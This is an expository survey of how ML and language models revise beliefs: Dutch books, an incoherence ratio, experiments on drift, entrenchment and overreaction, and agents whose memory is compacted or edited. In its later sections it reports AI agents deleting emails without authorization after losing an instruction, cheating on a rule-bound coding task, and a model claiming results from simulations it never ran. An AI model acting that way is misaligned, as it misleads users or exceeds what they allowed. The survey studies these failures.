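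### Three trades and a limit on liability

A bookmaker can take money from the incoherent model if it trades at prices equal to its expected values. The trades concern a ticket that pays $1 if Y is heads:

1. Before Z, the bookmaker sells the model the ticket for 60 cents.
2. Also before Z, he buys from the model a contract that pays whatever the model's price for the ticket turns out to be after Z. The model expects that price to average 50 cents, so it charges 50 cents.
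3. After Z, he buys the ticket back at the model's new price, which is 70 cents after heads and 20 cents after tails.

In cents, the model's results are:

| | Z is heads | Z is tails |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | −60 | −60 |
| Sells the contract on the later price | +50 | +50 |
| Pays out on that contract | −70 | −20 |
| Sells the ticket back | +70 | +20 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

The loss is certain and equals the gap between the present price and the expected later price. Lewis's Dutch book used a conditional bet, but this one needs only a contract on the model's own future price. The bookmaker can learn how the model updates by experimenting on a copy.

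A model that could bet without limit could lose any amount this way. Reason and colleagues therefore require its cash to always cover the most it might have to pay on the contracts it has sold, ignoring any contracts it holds that would offset them. Suppose the model starts with $100 and makes the three trades n times. It then has 100 − 0.1n dollars in cash and has sold n tickets that might cost it $1 each, so n can't exceed 100 − 0.1n. The largest possible n is about 90.9, at which the model loses $9.09, or about 9% of its wealth.

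With a gap of D in place of 0.1, the same steps give

Largest share of wealth lost = D / (1 + D)

Here D is the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For a coin, this is the difference in the probability of heads. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the bookmaker trades tickets on the event where P and Q differ most.

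No other set of trades in contracts on Y or Z can take more from the model. Every trade is fair at the model's prices when it is made, so a sure loss can only come from the contracts on Y that the model took on before the update, which P and Q value differently. The two values differ by at most D times the range between the contracts' best and worst results. If the sure loss is a share L of the model's wealth, the limit on liability keeps that range to at most 1 − L. So L is at most D × (1 − L), which rearranges to the formula above. Even when D is 1, its maximum, the model loses at most half its wealth in one update.

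### The incoherence ratio

It is hard to estimate D from a limited number of updates, because chance variation makes P and Q look further apart than they are. Reason and colleagues instead measure how much of a model's movement is predictable in advance. Their incoherence ratio, written Ψ, is

Ψ = (average shift)² / (variance of the shifts)

The incoherent coin model shifts by +0.1 after heads and by −0.4 after tails. Its average shift is −0.1 and the variance is 0.06, so Ψ is 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17. A coherent model has a Ψ of zero, and a model that shifts by the same amount after every outcome has an infinite Ψ. Reason and colleagues represent more complicated predictions as lists of numbers and measure the distances between the lists.

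Dividing by the variance makes a model that moves a lot comparable with one that barely moves. It also means that Ψ doesn't measure how much a bookmaker could win. Adding random noise to a model's updates without changing their average lowers Ψ but leaves the bookmaker's profit the same.

Since a small positive estimate of Ψ may be due to chance, Reason and colleagues also provide a test of exact coherence, which is itself a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. In each round, the model generates some data and updates on them, and the gambler bets that its prediction will shift in the same direction as the average of its earlier shifts. After each round,

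New wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × result)

The result is between −1 and 1, and the gambler chooses a stake of at most 1/2 before the round begins. If the model is coherent, the average result is zero whatever the gambler's strategy, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The experimenter can therefore stop and declare the model incoherent as soon as the gambler has $20. Against the incoherent coin model, a gambler who already knew the direction and always staked the maximum would typically need about 100 rounds to reach $20. If the gambler never reaches $20, the model may still be incoherent, with a drift too small to detect in the time allowed.

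### Two ways to update the same predictions

The most controlled experiment used Gaussian processes, which predict an unknown function by giving a bell curve of likely values at each input. An exact Gaussian process updates by conditioning, but this is slow for large datasets, so engineers often use a sparse version that summarizes the data with a smaller set of "inducing points". Reason and colleagues set 200 tasks in which a model received 24 data points and then updated on 8 more. One sparse version kept its inducing points when it updated, and another chose new ones. Both made identical predictions before the update, so they differed only in how they updated.

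The error in this table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares each model's updated predictions with those of the exact process:

| Inducing points | Ψ, points kept | Ψ, points re-chosen | Error, points kept | Error, points re-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.124 | 1.16 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 14 | 0.066 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
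| 18 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 24 | 0.012 | 0.000005 | 0.0053 | 0.0000002 |

Within each version, a finer approximation was more coherent. But with 10 points, the version that chose them again had more than nine times the Ψ of the other, though both were equally accurate after the update. A high Ψ means that a model's earlier and later predictions disagree, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

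The test never rejected the exact process. In 99% of tasks it rejected a transformer trained on similar functions, but it rejected the sparse version that kept 22 points in only 40%, even though both had a Ψ of 0.013. How quickly the gambler's wealth grows depends mainly on the absolute size of the average shift, which Ψ does not measure.

### Accurate models that drift

Reason and colleagues then turned to eight real datasets, on subjects such as concrete strength, credit approval and heart disease. Three called for predicting a number and five for predicting a category. The median values of Ψ for some of the models were:

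| Model | Predicting numbers | Predicting categories |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logistic regression, single best fit | – | 0.007 |
| TabPFN, two variants | 0.10 and 0.12 | 0.07 and 0.13 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| BART | 0.71 | – |
| CatBoost | 0.90 | 0.27 |

A model with a Bayesian design isn't necessarily coherent. BART, a Bayesian method that averages many decision trees, was less coherent than nearest neighbours, which just looks up similar cases. Most of BART's drift came from its random sampling, since rerunning it on the same data moved its predictions at least as much as updating it on new data did. Ordinary logistic regression, which keeps only one best estimate of each parameter, was almost coherent. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) had already found that common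 approximations for Bayesian neural networks update inconsistently and forget older data.

TabPFN is a transformer that reads a table of examples in its context and predicts missing entries without changing its weights. A TabPFN variant was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets. Yet on every dataset with categories, TabPFN's Ψ was at least about ten times that of a simple Bayesian approximation that was nearly coherent and usually less accurate. The evidence on TabPFN is thinner than on the other models because its computational demands limited Reason and colleagues to one split of each dataset, compared with ten for the others.

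Other work on this type of model reports similar results. *TabMGP* (2025) compared TabPFN's current predictions with its expected next ones, and Reason and colleagues cite this as evidence that TabPFN isn't exactly coherent. *Position* (2025) reports that similar networks become slightly overconfident over the first few data points they generate, and then stabilize. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) also finds violations of a related condition, which it applies to the columns of a table instead of to successive data points.

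Values of Ψ are comparable only within one problem. The models ranked in much the same order on every dataset, but their values varied widely between datasets. One method scored 0.008 on one dataset and 0.12 on another.

### Equivalent formulas that choose different data

Nobody offered these models any bets, but incoherence can also cause trouble when a model helps to choose its own training data. In active learning, the model scores each observation it could request by how much it expects that observation to reduce its uncertainty. Two standard formulas for the score are

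Entropy form = H(P) − average of H after the update

Mutual-information form = H(Q) − average of H after the update

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that for a coin is highest at a probability of 0.5. Users treat the formulas as interchangeable because the two give the same result whenever P equals Q. For the incoherent coin model, seeing the next toss scores 0.106 on the first formula and 0.126 on the second. If another observation scored 0.115 on both, it would rank above the toss on the first formula and below it on the second.

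In one experiment, a regression model that ignored correlations between its parameters started with 25 data points and picked 100 more. Reason and colleagues measured its extra prediction error compared with the same model trained on data that an exact Bayesian had picked. The extra error was 0.270 when the model chose points by the entropy form, 0.156 when it chose at random, and 0.008 when it chose by the mutual-information form. The model and its predictions were the same for the entropy and mutual-information forms, so the difference between those two results came from the formula.

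When the data contained much less noise, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were badly wrong, and the better formula, the mutual-information form, did about as well as random choice (0.920 compared with 0.929). The formula removes an inconsistency from the score, but it still relies on the model's predictions.

A larger experiment covered eight approximate neural-network models in 1,000 simulated tasks. In each task, the model chose one of ten batches of data to learn from. The entropy and mutual-information forms selected different batches in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, but always selected the same batch for an exact Bayesian. A third formula, also equivalent in theory, differed from the mutual-information form in only 1% to 20% of decisions. The entropy form led to worse predictions on average for all eight models, though for one of them the difference could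 be due to chance. Its choice was still the better one in 37% to 49% of the cases where the two forms differed.

Four of the models show how little Ψ reveals about the cost of a disagreement, meaning the extra prediction error from following the entropy form:

| Model | Ψ | Decisions with a disagreement | Average cost of a disagreement | Error before the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.010 | 26% | 0.0035 | 0.17 |
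| Bayes by backprop | 0.010 | 80% | 0.030 | 0.36 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.047 | 38% | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 0.056 | 0.48 |

The transformer and Bayes by backprop were equally incoherent, but the cost of a disagreement was more than eight times as high for the less accurate of the two. Across all eight models, the average cost had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's error before the update and only 0.24 with Ψ. Reason and colleagues conclude that the cost of a disagreement depends mainly on accuracy rather than incoherence. This conclusion holds less well for individual disagreements, where the correlation with error was only 0.21, and the 0.90 correlation is based on only eight models. Ψ was better at predicting how far incoherence distorted the scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 within a task.

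### Passing without conditioning

Every agent that conditions satisfies the martingale property, but so do some agents that don't. Take the earlier agent with credence 0.5 in H and a test that it believes to be right 80% of the time, so that conditioning would move it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. An agent that swaps the two, moving to 0.2 after a positive result and to 0.8 after a negative one, has an average later credence of

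0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

For predictions of H, the agent's D and Ψ are therefore both zero, and the three trades earn the bookmaker nothing. But the agent uses the test badly. If offered the earlier bet, which wins 10 if H is true and loses 12 if it is false, the agent would accept only after a negative result. By its own earlier credences, that policy is worth −3.8, while conditioning is worth 2.8.

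*Martingale Score* (2025) describes the martingale property as the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality. This is true in the sense that a conditioning agent that thought the test was right only 20% of the time would change its credence in H exactly as the swapping agent does. The swapping agent is at fault because it didn't think that before the test, and its credences in H alone don't reveal this.

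Asking about the combined claim that H is true and the result is positive would expose it. Before the test, the agent's credence in this claim is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Afterwards, the credence is 0.2 if the result is positive and 0 if negative, for an average of 0.1. D is now 0.3, and a bookmaker trading tickets on the combined claim could take 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, of the agent's wealth. Reason and colleagues' definition allows for targets like this one, but many models make no prediction about the combined claim, so there is nothing to compare with their later behaviour.

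A model can also be coherent and wrong about the world. For example, a model that gives every coin a 0.5 probability of heads and never learns anything is coherent. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows more generally that a forecaster can have nothing to correct by the standard of its own predictions and still be inferior to another forecaster when judged by the process that produces the data.

None of these experiments involved policy-dependent payoffs, because a model's error didn't depend on what it would have done with different data. The measurements therefore can't show whether acting on conditioned beliefs is the best plan. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that conditions has credence 0.5 in heads before the toss and then moves to 1 or 0, so its average later credence is 0.5 and its Ψ is zero. An updateless agent can have the same credences and the same Ψ, but it pays Omega on tails,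 while the updating agent refuses.

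## Experiments on how language models revise beliefs in context

A language model's answers depend on the text in its context, so they can change even when its weights don't. To test whether models respond to new text by conditioning, researchers have had them continue series of coin tosses, write out their reasoning about forecasts, plan chemistry experiments, price bets and read political books.

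### Coin tosses and repeated answers

Falck and colleagues tested six models from 2023 or earlier, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. They gave each model the results of 50 tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, had it generate 25 or 100 more, and repeated this many times. They checked whether the share of heads stayed the same on average along the generated series, as the martingale property requires, and compared the results with the range a Bayesian model would produce. They didn't ask the models for credences.

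Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, they left it more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about patients' symptoms and diseases.

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each toss, it has a 22% chance of making at least one in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. The failures over long series may therefore come partly from occasional lapses rather than from a consistent rule that differs from conditioning.

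Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, measured beliefs more directly, by reading off the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B assigned to each option in multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Those answers added no new information about the question, yet the model's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off.

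Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. They asked the question in the ordinary way and put the resulting "seed" answers in the context, and they fine-tuned the models so that early predictions matched later ones. Combining the two methods worked best.

A model's beliefs can be stable but inaccurate. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but the beliefs it settled on after answering repeatedly were right only 50% of the time. Starting with five seed answers brought this back to 78%. However, the seeds increased the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on the same questions, from 0.13 without seeds to 0.20 with five.

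The coin-toss models behaved well at first and worse later, while the models that answered repeatedly drifted early and improved later. This difference may come from how much text they started with. The coin-toss models had 50 results to continue, whereas the other models started with no answers, and giving them a few seed answers greatly reduced the early drift.

### Entrenchment and overreaction

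*Martingale Score* tests whether a model's present credence predicts how that credence will change, using six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models reasoned step by step about future events, about contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and about whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a credence between 0 and 1 to each step. The score is the slope M in

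change in credence = M × credence before + constant

The martingale property implies that regressing a coherent model's changes in credence on its prior credences gives a slope of zero. With a slope of 0.1, a credence of 0.8 will on average rise by 0.05 more than a credence of 0.3. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, because the model's beliefs move further in the direction they already lean.

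When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Instructions made little difference, with an average of 0.072 for models told to think critically and 0.082 for models told to stick to their initial view. Debate made more difference in forecasting, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero when two copies of a model argued opposite sides.

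A positive score doesn't show that reasoning has made a belief worse, because a model would also get one if it started with cautious probabilities near 0.5 and its reasoning then gave good grounds for more confident ones. But initial caution probably doesn't fully explain the positive scores, because the forecasting set-ups with scores further from zero tended to predict less accurately.

These models mostly reasoned about material they already had. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead gave models new evidence at every step. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model had to find the best combination of ingredients or conditions for a task, such as the solvent, base and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it chose a batch of experiments and then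 saw the results.

Akke and colleagues estimated each model's beliefs by having GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and assign a probability that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the ingredients the model chose, and the two estimates correlated at 0.76.

All five models overreacted to new results. The slope was negative, meaning high credences tended to fall and low ones to rise. The first update was about three times as large as later ones. The overreaction was similar when the prompt replaced chemical names with generic labels, and when it disguised the whole task as a choice among things like cars and animals. The overreaction therefore doesn't seem to depend on what the models know about chemistry.

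### Correcting for a noisy judge

A judge that reads beliefs from text makes errors, and these errors can make a coherent model appear to overreact. If the judge's reading of the current credence happens to be too high, the credence looks high and the next change looks like a fall. For a model that conditions perfectly, the measured slope is then

−(variance of the errors) / (variance of true credences + variance of the errors)

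If the true credences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.04, the slope is about −0.038, even though the true slope is zero.

Akke and colleagues corrected for this by using the reading from one step earlier:

corrected slope = covariance of the next change with the earlier reading / covariance of the current and earlier readings

The correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If they are, an error in the earlier reading affects neither the current reading nor the next one, so it doesn't bias the result. On a simulated agent that conditioned exactly, the original method gave a slope of −0.035, while the corrected one gave 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero.

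They also measured excess movement, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a conditioning agent, the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. An agent whose credence keeps swinging between 0.3 and 0.7 moves a lot without becoming more certain, which suggests overreaction. Noise inflates this measure too, but the models still overreacted after a similar correction.

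The correction can't explain why *Martingale Score* found entrenchment. Independent errors push the slope down, so removing them would make its positive scores larger.

The evidence for overreaction still depends on imperfect measurements of belief. The beliefs that GPT-5-mini extracted were overconfident compared with the true results, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the overconfidence came from GPT-5-mini and how much from the models being studied. Beliefs inferred from choices gave the same result, but a model that tries varied ingredients in order to learn will look as though its beliefs are moving even if they aren't.

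The growing list of results in the context also affected what the models chose. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of the reasoning samples but kept proposing combinations close to ones already on the list. Akke and colleagues then removed the list and let the models learn from past results only through a statistical tool. The models tried uncertain options much more often, but their overall performance didn't reliably improve.

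### Bets in one chat and in several

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used Dutch books to check whether models' stated probabilities were coherent. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. They tested each of three requirements in ten scenarios: equivalent claims should have equal probabilities, the probabilities of an exhaustive set of alternatives should add up to 1, and a broader claim should be at least as probable as a narrower one.

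For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.35 to a score of at least 95% and 0.30 to a score of at least 90%. A bookmaker can sell the model a ticket for 35 cents that pays $1 if the score is at least 95%, and buy one from it for 30 cents that pays $1 if the score is at least 90%. The model has then spent five cents more than it received, and it can't recover the loss, because whenever the ticket it bought pays $1, it owes $1 on the ticket it sold.

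When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and requirement. When they asked all the related questions in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. They suggest that the models know the rules of probability but have nothing to keep their answers consistent across chats. Within one chat, a model can see its earlier answers and make the next one fit. Anyone who honoured the prices from all the separate chats, such as a company that used the model to quote odds, would bear the loss from their inconsistency.

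The bets in these books are simultaneous, and the model learns nothing about the event between quoting one price and the next. The tests therefore can't detect the fault that Lewis's bookmaker exploits. The agent that underreacts to weather forecasts would pass them, because its credences after the forecast are consistent with one another and conflict only with its earlier conditional credence. An experimenter looking for this fault in a language model would have to ask for a conditional price, give the model the news, and then ask for the new price.

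### Distance from the exact answer

Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing updating in two games. In Twenty Questions, the model asked yes-or-no questions about a hidden animal and kept a list of candidates with probabilities. They compared these probabilities with those obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal. If those judgments count as conditional credences, a mismatch is the kind of fault a diachronic Dutch book could exploit. However, the test doesn't isolate conditioning, because the model also revised its list of candidates during the game.

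In the other game, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify which of eight fictional classes a protein belonged to by choosing from six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and enough information to work out how likely each result was for each class, so the right answer could be calculated. The model couldn't have memorized it, because Filbry and colleagues generated each world from scratch.

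The study tested five models without step-by-step reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6 35B. After a few observations, all five models' probabilities were far from the exact ones. In both games, the average final probability they gave to the true answer was more than 0.3 below that of an agent that updated exactly. The exact agent also chose its own questions and experiments, so part of this gap came from the models' worse choices.

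The three models that supported reasoning did much better with it switched on. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their probabilities were close to exact however many results they saw, and Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as the exact agent did. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula, so the answer required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this but had no way to run a simulation. It reported results from simulations it hadn't run, or used approximations that were too rough, and its probabilities were far off. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the reference agent.

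### Debating and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied questions that usually have no exact answer to compare with. They asked a model for its view, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and then asked again. In tasks meant to change the model's view, models that disagreed about moral dilemmas or safety requests debated each other, or one tried to persuade the other, for up to ten rounds. In the other tasks, the model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or researched one on the web, and then answered political survey questions.

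Geng and colleagues measured stated beliefs by asking the model to choose between two positions. They measured behaviour by giving it a practical task in which each action, such as booking a vegan restaurant, implied a position. This table gives the percentage of cases in which each changed, with stated beliefs before the slash and behaviour after it. The persuasion figures are for a persuader who supplied relevant facts.

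| | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

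Debate and persuasion changed more answers than reading and research did, but the results aren't directly comparable because the questions were different. The debates used questions on which the models already disagreed. A model's answers can also vary when nothing has been added to its context, so the smallest shifts, such as GPT-5's 1.7% after research, may be due to chance.

The models' stated beliefs and behaviour changed at different rates. In debates, GPT-5 changed its stated view more often than its behaviour, while Claude did the opposite. In longer persuasion sessions, stated views changed within the first few rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Even when the two rates are similar, a model may have changed its stated view on some questions and its behaviour on others.

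After reading a political text, models tended to move towards its views. The shift was larger for conservative texts, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and so had more room to move towards conservative views.

### Learning or drift

A language model that changes its answer isn't necessarily making a mistake, since an agent that updates by conditioning should often change its mind when it learns a fact or hears a good argument. Two reasoners who respect each other's judgment should also both revise their views when they find they disagree. Whether a change counts as learning depends on how the new answer compares with the one the model would have given beforehand, conditional on the same evidence.

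The repeated answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment are the clearest case of drift, since the model received no information about the question. In the chemistry tasks, the models received real data and should have changed their beliefs, but they changed them by the wrong amount.

Reading a political book is harder to classify. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 that a policy reduces crime, then reads a book arguing that it does. If the model assigns a 90% chance to such a book being written if the policy works, and an 80% chance if it doesn't, the book's existence should raise its credence only to about 0.53. If its credence rises to 0.7, it is treating the book as much stronger evidence than those probabilities imply. But the book may also contain facts that are new to the model, and these could justify a larger change.

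Geng and colleagues tested whether facts caused the changes in answers by hiding the sentences most relevant to each survey question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time on the selected questions, both when it read the full text and when the 200 most relevant sentences were hidden. They conclude that the changes come mainly from the text's general framing. The result is good evidence that the relevant sentences weren't necessary, but they may have been sufficient, because Grok also changed its answer 90% of the time when it read only the 50 most relevant ones. DeepSeek's results were less clear, partly because it changed few answers to begin with.

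An experimenter could test for drift more directly by telling the model which book it is about to read and asking for its credences before it starts. Over many such books, a coherent model shouldn't expect its credences to move towards the views in the books, because it already knows those views. If its credences reliably move that way, either the books were more convincing than the model had reason to expect or its beliefs are drifting.

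This test only makes sense for questions of fact. Many of Geng and colleagues' questions are about values, such as whether to support gun control, and no bet could pay out on the correct answer. The Dutch book and accuracy arguments don't determine how far an argument should move someone on such a question. A model might also change its answers to match what it thinks the user wants, without changing its credences. Measuring behaviour doesn't rule this out, since a model can adapt its actions for the same reason.

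### Whether newer models explain the disagreements

The sharpest disagreement is between *Martingale Score*, which found entrenchment, and Akke and colleagues, who found overreaction. The two studies used different tasks and different generations of models. Akke and colleagues think that models become entrenched when they reason without new data and overreact when data arrive. But no model was tested in both studies, so we can't tell from them whether the task or the model generation is responsible.

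Other results suggest that newer models aren't always more coherent. In the coin-toss tests, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may have harmed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In ProteinWorld without reasoning, weaker models did no better than guessing. Newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. Switching on reasoning in the same models helped far more than using a newer model.

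Reasoning doesn't explain everything either. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had a positive score in all nine set-ups where it worked alone, and the five models in the chemistry tasks overreacted even though they reasoned before each choice. The most likely explanation is that the ProteinWorld prompts included how strongly each result supported each hypothesis, so the models only had to calculate. In the chemistry tasks, the models had to judge the strength of the evidence themselves. A model can therefore apply Bayes' rule almost perfectly to numbers in a prompt and still give too much weight to the latest result when it has to estimate the numbers itself.

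## Which norms apply when memory or weights are altered

Conditioning is a rule for learning, but an AI system can change without learning anything. Software may shorten or clear the system's context when the context gets too long. People and programs can write or edit memories that the system will read in later sessions, and developers can retrain the weights or replace the model. When new evidence arrives and payoffs are ordinary, an agent that conditions is already carrying out the plan it would have judged best beforehand. After these other changes, it is less clear what the later system should believe, whether earlier plans still bind it, and who bears the loss if the earlier and later systems work against each other.

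### What a summary leaves out

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task may produce more. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI mostly handle this by context compaction. When the text nears the limit, typically at 90 to 95%, the software asks a model to summarize the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary.

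By default, the same model usually writes the summary of an agent's context and reads it, but some prompts imply that a different agent will continue the task. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex CLI's prompts, which request a "handoff summary for another LLM" and later introduce the summary as another language model's work. *RECAP* (2026) uses similar wording but keeps the original task prompt and the latest step alongside the summary.

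Salle and colleagues tested whether repeated summaries preserve rules that appear only in the original context. Their agents had to rebuild a command-line program and were told not to copy the original, use the internet or base the new version on the old one. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of these three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth omitted 2.7, even though the summarizing prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Once a rule is dropped, later summaries have nothing to restore it from. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7.

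The agents that cheated began before the first summary, so these omissions don't explain why they cheated. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the omissions, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary omitted 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building from the files on disk, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation.

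Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured what an agent does after losing such an instruction. They asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction was missing from the summary. When they repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

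The agent had received no evidence that it was now allowed to delete emails. The instruction still applied, whether or not the agent remembered it, because the user hadn't withdrawn it. The user bore the loss. This holds whether or not the agent after compaction is the same agent as before, since a human assistant who took over the inbox halfway through would also have been bound by the instruction.

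Summarizing earlier might help. On one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, summaries kept about 90% of such instructions when the context was a tenth of its usual length, and a smaller share as the context grew. But an agent that summarizes earlier also summarizes more often, and Salle and colleagues found that losses accumulate from one summary to the next.

### Treating a memory as testimony

An agent that can't recover the original text can treat a summary as testimony, a report whose reliability it has to estimate. It then conditions on the fact that the summarizer produced this summary, without assuming that the summary is accurate or complete. The agent in Gallow's card example avoided exploitation in the same way, by conditioning on which announcement the informant had made.

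On this approach, omissions are evidence too, though often weak evidence. In the inbox experiment, only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Suppose that users give such an instruction in half of all sessions and that the summarizer never invents one. If an agent finds no instruction in its summary, its credence that the user gave one should be

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

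An agent that assumed the summary was complete would have a credence of 0 that deleting is forbidden, and would start deleting. An agent with a credence of 0.43 should ask first, since a question inconveniences the user much less than a lost email.

Some parts of a summary are more reliable than others. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, had a model check 26,881 entries from the summaries of a widely used agent system, looking for each entry's source in the agent's tool outputs or the previous summary. It found no source for 3% of exact identifiers, 11% of constraints and 68% of to-do items. These are upper bounds, because the checking model tended to miss support that existed. An entry counted as unsupported could also be correct, for example if it restated the user's original request.

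Even so, unsupported entries led to failures. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out an entry in its summary. The tools' outputs supported only four of these entries and contradicted three. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summarizer listed the next step as sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The user's original request was still in the context, but the agent followed the summary's version.

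Hermes, another agent system, prefaces each summary with a notice to treat it as background, "NOT as active instructions". Min and Chen instead delete the entries that have no source, and report that this makes agents 2.1% to 8.9% more reliable across repeated runs. An agent that has lost information often has good reason to follow a plan made when that information was available. But it needs some assurance that the plan was based on that information rather than guessed by the summarizer.

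Edited memories are harder to deal with, because an edit may leave no trace. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden discusses an example from Frank Arntzenius in which a fair coin decides whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, someone replaces your memory of the journey with a memory of the mountains when you arrive. If you go by the mountains, you are certain of this on the way, but when you arrive you know that you would have the same memory whichever way you had come. The memory is therefore no evidence of your route, and Hedden concludes that your credence that you came by the mountains should drop to 0.5. Conditioning doesn't permit this drop, because you learned nothing relevant when you arrived.

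A trader could exploit the drop in confidence. On either road, you would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if you took that road. Once in the city, you would sell it for 50 cents. But if you could read the ticket there, and remembered that you would only have bought one you knew would win, you would know which road you had taken and refuse to sell. A record that the editor couldn't reach can therefore be better evidence than a memory, so an AI system with an editable memory should check it against transaction logs or files that the same person or program couldn't have changed.

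### Two versions and one account

Replacing a model can create a conflict between versions that each have coherent beliefs. *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen, 1991) criticizes diachronic Dutch books. As Miller (2022) recounts the argument in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, a bookmaker can use the same method on two people at once. If a husband and wife disagree about the weather, the bookmaker can bet with each and take money from their joint bank account. People can disagree without either being irrational, so Christensen concludes that a bookmaker's profit from one person at two times doesn't show that the person is irrational either.

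Suppose a company's old trading model has a credence of 0.4 in some claim and its replacement has a credence of 0.6. A trader buys a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true from the old version for 40 cents, then sells the same kind of ticket to the new version for 60. In cents, the results are:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, which sold a ticket | −60 | +40 |
| New version, which bought one | +40 | −60 |
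| Shared account | −20 | −20 |

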